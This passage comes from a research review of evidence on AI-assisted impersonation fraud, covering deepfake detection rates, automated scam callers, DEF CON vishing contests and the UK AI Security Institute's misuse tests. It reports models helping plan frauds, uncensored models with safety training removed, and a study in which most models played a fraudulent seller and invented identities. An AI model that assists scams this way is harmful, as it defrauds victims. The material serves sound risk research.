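Language also affects how well listeners detect fakes. The 28 Spanish speakers in the study by López-Jareño and colleagues judged 66% of Spanish clips correctly but only 55% of Japanese ones, close to guessing. They also did better on interviews (66%) than on audiobooks (55%), presumably because spontaneous speech is harder to copy than reading aloud. A fraudulent call would be harder to detect in the victim's second language and easier to detect if the conversation were informal.

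### Recorded and live video

Viewers of deepfake video vary more than listeners in how many fakes they accept as real. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in person, 31 of them with normal hearing, on clips with swapped faces, altered lips or fake voices. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people were equally confident when judging real and deepfake videos. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,901 undergraduates 70 short clips each from an older public collection. *BabelFake* (2026) includes human ratings for several ways of making a fake, and the table below gives those for one face-swapping tool, Inswapper.

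| Test | Medium | People | Real clips accepted as real | Fakes accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Müller and Choong | Voice | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |
| Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants | Video and voice | 31 | 89% | 13% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 195 | 79% | 28% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Video | 1,901 | 75% | 50% |
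| *BabelFake*, Inswapper only | Video | Not given | 88% | 50% |

The oldest fakes fooled people as often as any, so the quality of the fakes can't fully explain the results. Pasternak and colleagues' participants sat with a researcher, could replay each clip and had to explain every answer, while the undergraduates went through 70 clips online. How carefully people check probably matters about as much as how good the fake is, and a frightened or hurried victim doesn't check carefully. The *BabelFake* result rests on 20 samples, too few to tell a rate of 50% from 30% or 70%.

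Pasternak and colleagues chose their face-swapping model partly because it underlies Haotian AI, software marketed for live fraud. The 80 participants caught 89% of the clips with swapped faces and 82% of those with altered lips or converted voices. Deaf participants caught only 41% of the clips in which just the voice was fake, but they did about as well as hearing participants when the picture was fake too.

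Two experiments compare AI with human impersonators, the most important baseline for judging how much AI helps an impostor. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed people silent videos of celebrities, face swaps and real look-alikes. The viewers accepted 32% of the face swaps of people they knew, but only 5% of the look-alikes. For speech, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with political speeches in which synthetic voices were harder to spot than a voice actor's imitation. A gang that once needed a mask or a mimic can therefore probably do better with software, at least in a recording.

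Live face swaps are harder to assess because researchers have mostly tested them against software. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), six volunteers took automatic identity checks with other people's faces swapped onto their own, using a single computer with a gaming graphics card. The researchers matched each face to the volunteer's gender and ethnic group, since a mismatch in either most reliably breaks a swap. A gang therefore still needs a performer who roughly resembles the target, as it did with a mask. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), software that tracked where callers were looking distinguished live fakes from real people with about 83% accuracy.

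There seems to be no published test in which people judge a live face swap while talking to it. Live swaps are probably less convincing than the recorded videos used in tests, because researchers can remove faulty clips beforehand. Pasternak and colleagues, for example, made more than 1,000 candidate clips and removed those with visible or audible faults.

### How a real call differs

Most of these volunteers judged strangers, while many victims know the person whose voice they think they hear. The evidence on whether familiarity helps people detect fakes is mixed. López-Jareño and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people detected about 80% of fakes of familiar voices and 50% of unfamiliar ones, but in their own test knowing the celebrity made no significant difference (77% against 74%). Arisoy and colleagues' viewers did slightly worse with familiar faces. CREST's *Synthetic celebs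 fabricated family* suggests that familiarity may not help because listeners judge a familiar speaker by what they know of the person as well as by the voice. Tests with celebrities are also a poor guide to how well parents would detect a fake of their own child.

Volunteers in an authenticity test also know that some clips are fake. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which some viewers were not warned. Of these, those who saw only real videos were almost as likely to report something odd as those whose videos included a deepfake. When the researchers asked viewers to pick the fake out of five videos, 21.6% succeeded, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Tests with warned volunteers therefore probably overstate how often people would detect a fake in an ordinary phone call.

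The sound was also cleaner than on a phone call. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and hesitations from both the human and AI voices, which took away some signs of a real person. A bad line can help the attacker by hiding faults, as it probably did for the fake Le Drian.

Live conversation could help either the target or the caller. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged authenticity more accurately when clips were longer. A target can also ask a question that only the real person could answer, as the Ferrari executive did. But a caller can keep the target frightened and busy. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of the other person's voice and that person's own phone number. The recipients found the combination highly persuasive, especially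 for a family emergency, though 14 people are too few to give a success rate. The participants proposed a family code word as a defence, which works however good the clone is.

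## Experiments with automated callers

To measure how many people give a fraudulent caller what he asks for, researchers have to make a real or simulated scam call. The earliest experiment in this section used recorded messages without conversational AI, so it provides a baseline for later automated callers.

### Recorded scam calls in 2017

In March 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues called 3,000 work phones of staff and faculty at Arizona State University, who did not know about the study. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) compares ten versions of a fraudulent call, each made to 300 randomly chosen numbers. A machine dialled, played a message and asked the person to press 1 to continue. Anyone who did so heard a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which identity thieves can use. The system recorded whether the person pressed a digit, but not which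 one.

Of the 3,000 people, 148 (4.9%) entered something. In a survey at the end of the call, 37 people said the call had not convinced them, and a few mentioned entering false digits. Tu and colleagues counted the other 111, or 3.7%, as possibly tricked. Most calls reached an answering machine, so the rate among people who heard the message was much higher. Only 256 people pressed 1 to continue, and the 111 are 43% of them.

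The organisation the caller claimed to represent made the biggest difference. Two messages in the name of the IRS, one about a lawsuit and one about an unclaimed tax return, possibly tricked 3 people out of 600. Two messages from an invented payroll department at the university, about withheld pay and a bonus, possibly tricked 39 out of 600. The IRS calls came from a Washington number and the payroll calls from a local one, which could explain part of the gap. But the story mattered too, because the lawsuit message tricked 2% when it also came from a local number, against 7% for the message about withheld pay.

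The test by Tu and colleagues doesn't support the claim in their abstract that a spoofed caller ID is a key factor with a significant effect. For one version of the payroll call, the university's telephone office made the name "W-2 Administration" (after an American tax form) appear on the phone's display. 10.3% of people fell for that version, the highest rate in the experiment, against 7.0% for the same message without the name. If the name had no effect, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in seven. The test supported only one effect of the caller's number: 4% of people fell for the IRS lawsuit message when it came from a toll-free number, against 0.7% when it came from a Washington number.

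The voice made no clear difference. A human recording of the lawsuit message tricked six people, and a synthetic voice tricked two. An American accent tricked six, and an Indian accent tricked three. With so few victims, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But it shows that a synthetic voice from 2017, which some recipients found suspicious, could get 7% to 10% of an organisation's staff to enter part of a sensitive number if the story was right. This fraud could therefore work without AI improving the voice.

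The university's journalism school identified the scam within three hours and later emailed a warning to its staff. The telephone office blocked some of the calls because they were overloading its lines, and complaints stopped the study for about 12 hours. Tu and colleagues could ask the telephone office to unblock their calls, but a criminal could not. Cheap calls are therefore less useful for attacking a single organisation than for ringing strangers all over the country.

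### ViKing and the effect of warnings

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) described ViKing, an automated caller that, unlike a recorded message, could answer questions. ViKing combined OpenAI's language model GPT-4-Turbo with commercial speech recognition, an ElevenLabs stock voice and an ordinary telephone service. The final version of the study is *Sounds Vishy* (2025).

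The researchers paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each had a sheet of company information, some of it sensitive, and took three calls from ViKing. Two of the callers were harmless, such as a courier with a parcel. The third wanted the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all of them invented. The volunteers knew neither that the callers were machines nor that one of them was a fraudster. They fell into four groups of 60, which received increasingly explicit warnings:

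| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Gave the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 38% |
| The same, and fraudsters have already targeted the company by phone | 33% |

A few sentences of warning more than halved the success rate, although a third of the best-warned group still gave useful information away. All four figures are probably inflated, because the volunteers had nothing of their own at risk and their role included being helpful to callers. Of the 116 who gave nothing useful away, 61 refused and 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email. Putting callers off is an ordinary office habit, and it works whether or not anyone realises the caller is a machine.

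Once the researchers had revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight. But 52% of all the volunteers gave up the information, so if their recollections are right, at least a third did so despite suspecting a machine. People who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to be victims, so realism helped, but it wasn't necessary, at least for a request that sounded like routine business.

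A fraudulent call lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about 39 cents, or 21 cents a minute. ElevenLabs' speech made up 72% of that and the telephone line about 3 cents. Figueiredo and colleagues divided the cost of a call by the success rate to get a cost per success of $0.50 in the least-warned group and $1.16 in the best-warned one. List prices leave out test calls and faulty calls, which added $127 to the $422 bill for the calls that worked. An attacker would have such costs too, and would have to write the roughly 1,000 lines of code or pay someone to. Speech has since become cheaper. At the 8 cents a minute that ElevenLabs charged in November 2026, the same call would cost about 15 cents before telephone charges.

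The cost per success depends more on the success rate than on the price of a call. ViKing's volunteers had agreed to answer the phone and were paid to stay on the line. If only one conversation in 100 had ended in a disclosure, each success would have cost $39 at 2024 prices. That would still be cheap for a fraud that takes thousands of dollars from a victim, but it is more than 30 times the higher published figure.

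### Completing the theft during the call

ViKing only had to obtain a piece of information. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI could also use that information during the call. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can listen and speak, to a web browser and had it attempt five kinds of fraud, five times each. In one kind, it posed as a bank employee, obtained a password and a login code, and used them to move money out of a real Bank of America account.

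The researchers played a credulous victim who handed over whatever the caller asked for. Nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. This rate measures how reliably the software completed the steps, not how many people would believe the call, as Fang and colleagues point out. Many failures were transcription errors, such as a misheard password. The bank transfer took 26 browser actions and three minutes, and it worked in one of five attempts.

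Fang and colleagues report an average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam, but they counted only the cost of the successful attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one of the same kind, including the failures would raise the average to about $1.80 per success. The bank transfer was the most expensive scam because the model had to process the bank's long web pages, and its cost per success would rise from $2.51 to about $12.50.

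An attacker needs both the victim's cooperation and working software. If a third of targets gave up their password, as in ViKing's best-warned group, and the software then completed the theft 36% of the time, about 12% of calls would end in theft. Better software could raise that figure to at most 33%, unless calls also became more persuasive.

### A survey of 4,100 Americans

The largest study of AI callers so far is a survey experiment by Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, with 4,100 participants recruited to represent American adults who use the internet. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of a single call, rated the caller on five-point scales, and answered whether they would do what the caller asked. The study had 37 versions. The voices came from six AI systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini,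 OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs) and from human speakers for comparison. Four of the eight researchers work for Meta, which makes Llama.

The fraudulent calls used five stories. Two were supposedly about a MasterCard or Gmail account, one asked for a donation, one involved the police and a grandmother, and one was supposedly from a sister in distress, in a voice cloned with ElevenLabs. Overall, 16.5% of participants complied. The sister call had the highest compliance rate, at 36.1%.

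"Complied" here includes people who were unsure, so at most 16.5% said yes. The share who would have sent money could be much lower. Someone who is unsure in a survey might ring a relative to check, or might give in after another five minutes of pressure.

The story again had a large effect on compliance. The odds were about three times as high for the donation and grandmother calls as for the MasterCard call, and more than five times as high for the sister call. These odds correspond to compliance rates of roughly 10% for the MasterCard call and 24% for the donation call. The Gmail call did no better than the MasterCard call. A fraudster whose account-support calls rarely succeed would probably gain more from a more emotional story than from a better voice.

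The result for the sister doesn't show how much voice cloning adds, because the story and the voice changed together. A human speaker got 24.1% with the grandmother story and 32.6% with the donation story. If the 37 groups were about equal in size, each had some 110 people, which gives the sister call's 36.1% a margin of error of around nine percentage points. The human donation call's result is well within that margin. Everyone who heard the sister presumably heard the same recording and had to imagine the relationship. A clone of a real relative could do better because the listener would recognise the voice, or worse because the listener would notice what was wrong with it.

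Persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, ahead of how human the caller sounded. This held whether or not participants thought the caller was AI. The result is consistent with ViKing's, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person rated the caller's persuasiveness and then decided whether to comply. Anyone inclined to comply would naturally rate the caller as persuasive, so the two answers partly measure the same thing.

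Sounding human didn't earn callers much trust. Participants identified human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time and took them for AI the rest of the time. They judged Sesame, the most convincing system, to be AI 66% of the time, which is within the range for human callers. Heiding and colleagues interviewed 12 people, and several said that the voice made an AI-generated call more suspicious and that the same words seemed less artificial as text. People who often used AI were no better at recognising it than people who never did.

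Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI calls would be profitable with some of these voices, while human callers would lose money at American wages. This estimate depends heavily on how many of the unsure participants would really pay.

### Human and AI callers at DEF CON

The survey compared human and AI voices on recordings. Live callers were compared in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas where the Social Engineering Community holds an annual vishing contest. Teams research a real company for weeks, then call its employees from a soundproof booth in front of an audience. They score points for information such as which antivirus software the company uses or how staff lock up at night. The companies do not know about the contest, before or afterwards.

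In 2024 the organisers of DEF CON's vishing competition, JC and Stephanie Carruthers, both experienced at such calls, competed against AI callers built by Perry Carpenter and Lisa Flynn. Each side had 22 minutes. The AI callers met 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450, according to Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. Carpenter attributes the humans' win to a better cover story, which let them go for high-value objectives from the start. McKay (2024), in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*, also reports a narrow human victory.

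The contest was practically a draw. The 50-point margin is less than the average value of a single objective for either side, so one employee hanging up a minute earlier could have reversed the result. Carpenter concludes that an AI caller can definitely perform like an experienced social engineer, and the scores support him for this contest. He also writes that nobody who answered hesitated or seemed to suspect a machine. But he built the AI side and works for KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, and nobody can check his account against the calls because, as heise online's *Vishing* explains, consent laws rule out recording them.

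The rules made the contest easier than most fraud in one respect. McKay reports that contestants may not ask for passwords or personal data, frighten anyone, or pose as the police. An employee may chat about antivirus software with a caller to whom they would never give a password. The IRS gangs' threats would have broken the rules. So the result is better evidence about gathering information before an attack than about getting someone to pay.

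Carpenter reports that each service he used cost between nothing and $20 a month and that the instructions to the AI ran to about 1,500 words, but he doesn't give the cost of the labour. Stephanie Carruthers told DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the internet, that teams in the regular contest spend "hundreds of hours" preparing. If the AI side needed similar preparation, the 22 minutes of talking that the AI took over were a tiny part of the labour, and the savings would come from reusing the preparation for many calls.

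In a later DEF CON contest, the "Battle of the Bots", five teams competed using AI callers that phoned real people. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winners' account, reports that their caller persuaded someone to visit a web page and read back an error code. The rules barred people from speaking on the calls, but the winning team could choose the targets and switch between three AI personalities. The contest had no human callers, so the result can't show whether AI does better than a skilled person. It does suggest that the technical work had become easier, since the team rented a commercial platform built for customer service.

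### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The success rates in these experiments run from 3.7% to 77%, and an average of them would mean nothing.

| Study | Type of call | Person on the other end | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Recorded message | University staff, unwarned | Entered digits and did not later deny being convinced | 3.7% of numbers dialled |
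| Figueiredo and colleagues | Live AI caller | Paid volunteers in a role | Gave up invented information | 33% to 77% of volunteers |
| Fang and colleagues | Live AI caller | A researcher playing a credulous victim | The AI completed the theft | 36% of 25 attempts |
| Heiding and colleagues | Recording or transcript | Survey participants | Said they would or might comply | 16.5% of participants |
| Carpenter | Live AI and human callers | Company employees, unwarned | Gave out permitted information | 17 objectives for AI, 12 for humans |

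The percentages have different denominators. The rate in Tu and colleagues' experiment was 3.7% of numbers dialled but 43% of people who pressed 1, which is within ViKing's range. ViKing's volunteers resemble the people who pressed 1 because they had already decided to listen. A fraudster has to get people to listen before deceiving them, so a study that starts with willing listeners leaves out the step at which most calls fail.

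The studies also measure different behaviour. Tu and colleagues' recipients could give away a real number, ViKing's volunteers had an invented one, and Heiding and colleagues' participants only imagined a call. A survey can err in either direction. People may say they would refuse in order to look sensible, and nobody filling in a form feels the panic of a relative's emergency. Role-play more clearly raises the rate, since volunteers lose nothing by cooperating.

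Whether people expect a fraud also matters. Warnings alone cut ViKing's success rate from 77% to 33%, a bigger change than most comparisons between AI and human voices have produced. Listeners in tests like the one by Bhatti and colleagues are on guard from the start.

Nearly all of the callers were strangers to the people they called. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* staged calls with clones of real relatives and friends, but with too few people to give a success rate. Tu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which employees phoned 50 colleagues who knew them and got the online banking passwords of 32%. No software was involved, so this rate is a rough guide to what a flawless clone of a colleague might achieve. It is well below ViKing's rate with unwarned strangers in a role-play.

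To measure uplift properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people who don't expect a call to a live AI caller or a live human caller, with the same story and request. None of these studies did that. ViKing had no human callers, Heiding and colleagues used human voices but no conversation, and the 2024 contest had live human callers but only one team on each side. The evidence that AI callers match human ones therefore comes from recordings and a single 44-minute contest.

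### Models that have since been replaced

Most of the systems in these experiments are out of date. ViKing ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge was already behind GPT-4o when the final paper came out. Fang and colleagues used the first version of OpenAI's live voice service, which the company has since updated at least twice. The DirectDefense team's caller still used GPT-4o. The survey by Heiding and colleagues is from July 2026, but one of its six systems, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, dates from 2024, and OpenAI now also sells GPT-Live.

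Newer models should fix many of the technical faults. ViKing's callers sometimes talked over people who paused while spelling out a password. In a quarter of its calls, the AI took more than 2.1 seconds on average to answer, while DirectDefense reports less than 0.8 seconds. Fang and colleagues' 36% success rate would probably rise a lot with a current model, because newer systems are less likely to mishear a password or get lost on a bank's website.

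ViKing's success rate has less room to improve in this way. The researchers attributed only four of its 116 failures to bugs, and in 109 the person refused or put the caller off. A more natural voice might have won over some of these people, since volunteers who found the voice realistic were more likely to comply. But people who say company policy forbids giving out the number have already decided to follow the policy, however good the caller sounds.

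## Tests of how much AI helps a person prepare a fraud

AI can help a person prepare a fraud as well as automate the calls. The person can ask a chatbot for advice, information about a target or a draft message. The largest test of this help comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to help with three frauds and graded how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

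### The institute's study

The researchers worked with police and policy experts to choose three frauds that are common and do a lot of harm: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive (CEO fraud) and identity theft. In Britain, according to figures the paper cites, romance fraud costs victims £106 million a year and the average CEO fraud costs more than £10,000. For each fraud, the researchers imagined three kinds of offender: a lone person with few technical skills, a lone person who can program, and an organised group with specialised roles.

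The researchers divided each fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about the target, creating false identities or documents, contacting and deceiving the target, avoiding detection, and reaching more targets. Cash-out is not a separate stage, although the gangs that posed as the IRS needed a network of runners for it. At each stage the researchers sent one request and one follow-up, so a complete fraud took 12 requests. They wrote every request in advance and did not adapt it to the model's answers. With two wordings of each request, the full set of frauds came to 216 requests. Testing these across the models and their settings produced 20,088 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times.

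Each answer got two scores from 1 to 6, one for actionability (whether a criminal could use the answer directly) and one for information access (whether it offers more than a web search would).

| Mark | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic search finds |
| 3 | Tailored draft that still needs work | Organises information faster than manual research |
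| 4 | Material ready for use | Detailed guidance that covers likely problems |
| 5 | A tool that does tasks under human supervision | New insights and details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that does tasks almost unsupervised | Anticipates future developments |

There were too many answers for people to mark, so the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1. On actionability, it agreed with human experts a little less than the experts agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). On information access, it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.76). The paper's list of limitations contradicts these figures, describing information access as the weaker of the two.

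### Mostly low marks

On actionability, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% were ready to use or better. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or more. Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models give criminals relatively little informational help unless the criminals put a lot of effort into getting round the safeguards.

Actionability depended most on the choice of model. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, with their safety training removed, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more on actionability. On one set of requests, average scores ranged from 1.45 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher, which suggests that many low scores reflect refusals rather than lack of ability, since a refusal scores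 1 whatever the model is capable of. For a fraudster who can download an uncensored model, 22.5% is a better guide than 5.6%, though more than three-quarters of the uncensored models' answers still needed more work or were no use.

The summary of the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* overstates the role of open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards by attributing the high-scoring answers almost entirely to them. The two uncensored models supplied only about one in 15 of all answers, so even though 22.5% of their answers were ready to use, they account for roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use total. Most of the others must have come from models that still had their safety training. An ordinary commercial model, Mistral Medium, had the highest average for information access.

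Models gave more help with CEO fraud than with romance scams or identity theft, although the differences between types of fraud were smaller than those between models. CEO fraud is also the only one of the three that always involves posing as a particular person. Mai and colleagues suggest that models are worse at separating legitimate from harmful requests when the subject is persuasion than when it is technical. A message from a boss to the accounts department looks like ordinary office writing. The wording of the requests also changed the results considerably, most of all for identity theft.

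The kind of offender hardly mattered, but no real novices or gangs took part, so the finding applies only to the models. The imagined beginner and the imagined gang each got 12 requests, whereas a real gang could divide the work among several people and keep at it for weeks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that tests with one user and one session may understate what an organised group can do.

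### No voices, no users and no measured baseline

Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only text, while much of the reported fraud with AI involves images and video. Its results therefore don't apply to voice cloning or face swapping. The AI Security Institute says it is extending its tests of criminal uses to other media.

The study also has no measured baseline, because nobody timed people looking for the same information with a search engine. Instead, experts judged what a search would probably find, and the marking scale incorporates their judgement. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, Mai and colleagues described the comparison as one with a standard web search and concluded that the current risks from text models were "relatively minimal". The evidence supports only the wording of the March 2026 revision, which refers to the experts' assessment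 instead and limits the conclusion to help through information.

Nobody used the answers to prepare a fraud, so the marks don't measure how much AI helps a person do that. They also don't measure the most help AI could give, because the researchers made only simple attempts to get past refusals and expect that more skilled attempts would get more help.

Mishra and Varshney's *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring skill. In a laboratory, 30 novices tried to prepare a phishing email and a fake login page. All 15 who had an AI chatbot finished, in about three hours on average. Three of the 15 who had only the internet finished, and that group spent about seven hours.

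A larger trial, which tested hacking rather than fraud, found a much smaller effect from AI. The institute commissioned the trial, which is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a series of security challenges, half of them with AI. Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference could also be due to chance.

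The type of task probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. A chatbot can write an email or a simple web page in one go, whereas the hacking challenges took many steps, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. Researching and drafting a CEO fraud seems more like writing the email and the web page. But neither experiment tested that, and 15 people in each group is too few to say how large the saving would be.

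### The objection that capability tests miss cost

Criminals may use AI because it does their existing work for less, even if it does nothing new. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that capability tests show only whether a model can do a task. Whether criminals adopt it also depends on how much skill it takes to use and whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more people at once, and helps them avoid detection.

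Lukošiūtė and Swanda sent 100 realistic technical questions of the kind a hacker might ask to three leading models of 2024. The models answered more than 90% of them, and between a third and 55% of the answers were correct, depending on the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because the help made attackers somewhat faster without cutting their costs much, and it didn't let complete beginners carry out a whole attack.

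They make a similar point about phishing emails. One industry group's count of phishing attacks fell suddenly in 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The count then stayed about level, although anyone could use ChatGPT. Writing the emails was therefore probably not what limited how many attacks criminals could complete. Those figures end in 2024, though, and criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

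In both examples, AI looks less dangerous when costs are counted than it does in a capability test. Mai and colleagues cite the paper to warn that such tests may overestimate or misjudge the risk. But their own study may underestimate it, because AI could save a lot of labour even if it gets low marks for new or finished material.

On the study's marking scale for information access, an answer that organises information faster than a person could by hand gets a 3, which counts as one step above a web search in the summary figures. Of all the answers, 67.5% scored lower and 7.5% scored higher, so a quarter scored exactly 3. By the study's definition, about a third of the answers saved research time or did better.

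How much such a saving is worth depends on the fraud. Suppose a CEO fraud takes £10,000 when it works, one attempt in 200 works, and preparing each attempt takes five hours of labour at £10 an hour. (Only the £10,000 comes from the paper's figures.) Each attempt then brings in £50 on average and costs £50, so the fraudster makes nothing. If an assistant cuts the preparation to two hours without improving the fake message or the success rate, each attempt makes £30 on average, and the fraud becomes worth attempting.

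The gangs that posed as the IRS would have gained much less, because they spent so little on preparing each call.

### When the model does the work itself

The institute's requests asked the model for advice, and none had it talk to a target. Squire (2026), who works for the security company F-Secure, tested this in *I Do Intend to Deliver* by telling ten current models to play the seller in a common online scam. The seller offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The seller poses as an ordinary stranger, so this is not strictly an impersonation attack, but the work of chatting to targets is similar.

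Eight of the ten models played the fraudulent seller in nearly all of their conversations, without any special effort to defeat their safeguards. Models also played the buyers, who paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). The most willing sellers invented a name and telephone number when a buyer wanted proof of identity. Grok refused every time. Others, such as Claude Opus, usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which leaves the scammer with nothing.

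The 61% doesn't show how often real people would pay, because Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable and their instructions mentioned a simulation. The costs are more informative. Both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, and a scammer would pay only for the seller's side. A person typing for five minutes would cost about 5 cents at the wage the Indian callers reportedly earned in 2016, and 60 cents at the US federal minimum wage. Even if only one real buyer in 100 paid, the scammer would spend at most about $1.50 on conversations for each fee of $35 or $70. Real buyers might take longer to persuade, and the scammer would also need a way to cash out and marketplace accounts that survive moderation.

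A chat about patio furniture contains nothing a web search couldn't supply, and a person could write it just as well. The institute's scales don't measure how much cheaper AI makes such work. Automation counts only at marks 5 and 6 for actionability, when a model builds a tool, and very few answers reached those marks.

### The case for capability tests

One clear advantage of capability tests over trials with people is that they are much easier to repeat. The institute could send its 216 requests to each new model and compare the marks with those from February 2026. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the ways trials with people go wrong, such as people in the control group using AI without permission and companies updating a model halfway through. The hacking trial ran for months on models from 2025, and its 157 participants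 were too few to settle most of its questions.

The other argument is that repeated tests give early warning. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will want, so it makes sense to track many and notice when a model first shows one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda present this as the main objection to their own position, and answer that researchers cannot test everything and need some way to choose. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends using both cheap tests as a proxy for uplift and human studies for the scenarios that matter most.

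The institute's test could give such a warning if ordinary models began to score 5 or 6 on actionability. Mai and colleagues attribute the scarcity of those scores to the limits of the models of the time, the newest of which came out in 2025, so a repeat with current models might well produce more of them. But the scores depend on both a model's abilities and its refusals. If developers improve both abilities and safety training, the average score could stay low while uncensored copies give more help. Tracking the uncensored models separately would give a clearer signal.

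A capability test cannot detect a fall in price. If a model scores 3 this year and 3 next year at a tenth of the cost, the test shows no change, even though some frauds will have become profitable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses this problem for hacking. It uses test scores to estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. But it ties each estimate to a single test, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness. If that test does not measure the price of labour, the estimate can account for it only through the estimators' judgement.

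## Evidence on attacks that combine people and AI

How much labour a hybrid attack saves depends on which tasks people hand over to AI.

### Four ways of sharing the work

A fraudster can speak through voice conversion or a face swap, have AI draft replies and send them personally, or let AI make first contact and take over once somebody responds. A fraudster can also open a call with a clip of a relative's cloned voice and then pose as the relative's lawyer.

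| Arrangement | What people still do | What AI mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaks through converted voice or swapped face | All the talking | Finding a mimic or look-alike |
| AI drafts, person sends | Choose and send replies, keep track of victims | Language skill, some time per message |
| AI makes first contact, person closes | Talk to the few who respond | Hours spent on people who never pay |
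| Cloned clip opens, "lawyer" takes over | Nearly all the talking | Finding a mimic |

The cloned clip needs the least technology of the four. The target hears a frightened relative for a few seconds and has little chance to question the voice before the "lawyer" comes on the line.

Gangs divided calls among their members before they had AI. In the IRS fraud, an automated caller could now handle the first part of the call, with a person still playing the "senior treasury officer" in the second.

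### Who does the work in a scam compound

The most detailed evidence on how people and AI divide the work comes from romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone poses as a possible partner or friend for weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Romance-baiting falls just outside the definition of an impersonation attack because the fraudster usually plays an invented stranger, but much of the work is the same.

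For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025, mostly about compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

Researchers described a fraud in three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers first send large numbers of messages to strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or skeptical. Then they spend weeks or months building trust with the rest. Finally, they pass the victim to a senior specialist, who gets them to hand over money.

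In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, and the other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues judge that AI could readily take over the work of the 87%, because it consists of text and follows scripts. These workers' share of the costs is probably well below 87%, because forced workers cost their bosses little per person.

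The scripts had already removed much of the need for skill. A trafficking survivor from Malaysia said workers "just had to copy and paste", although they also had extensive training in manipulation. AI therefore has less skill to replace here than in the fraud that depended on Chikli's talent for impersonating a minister. It can still save time and let workers use languages they don't speak.

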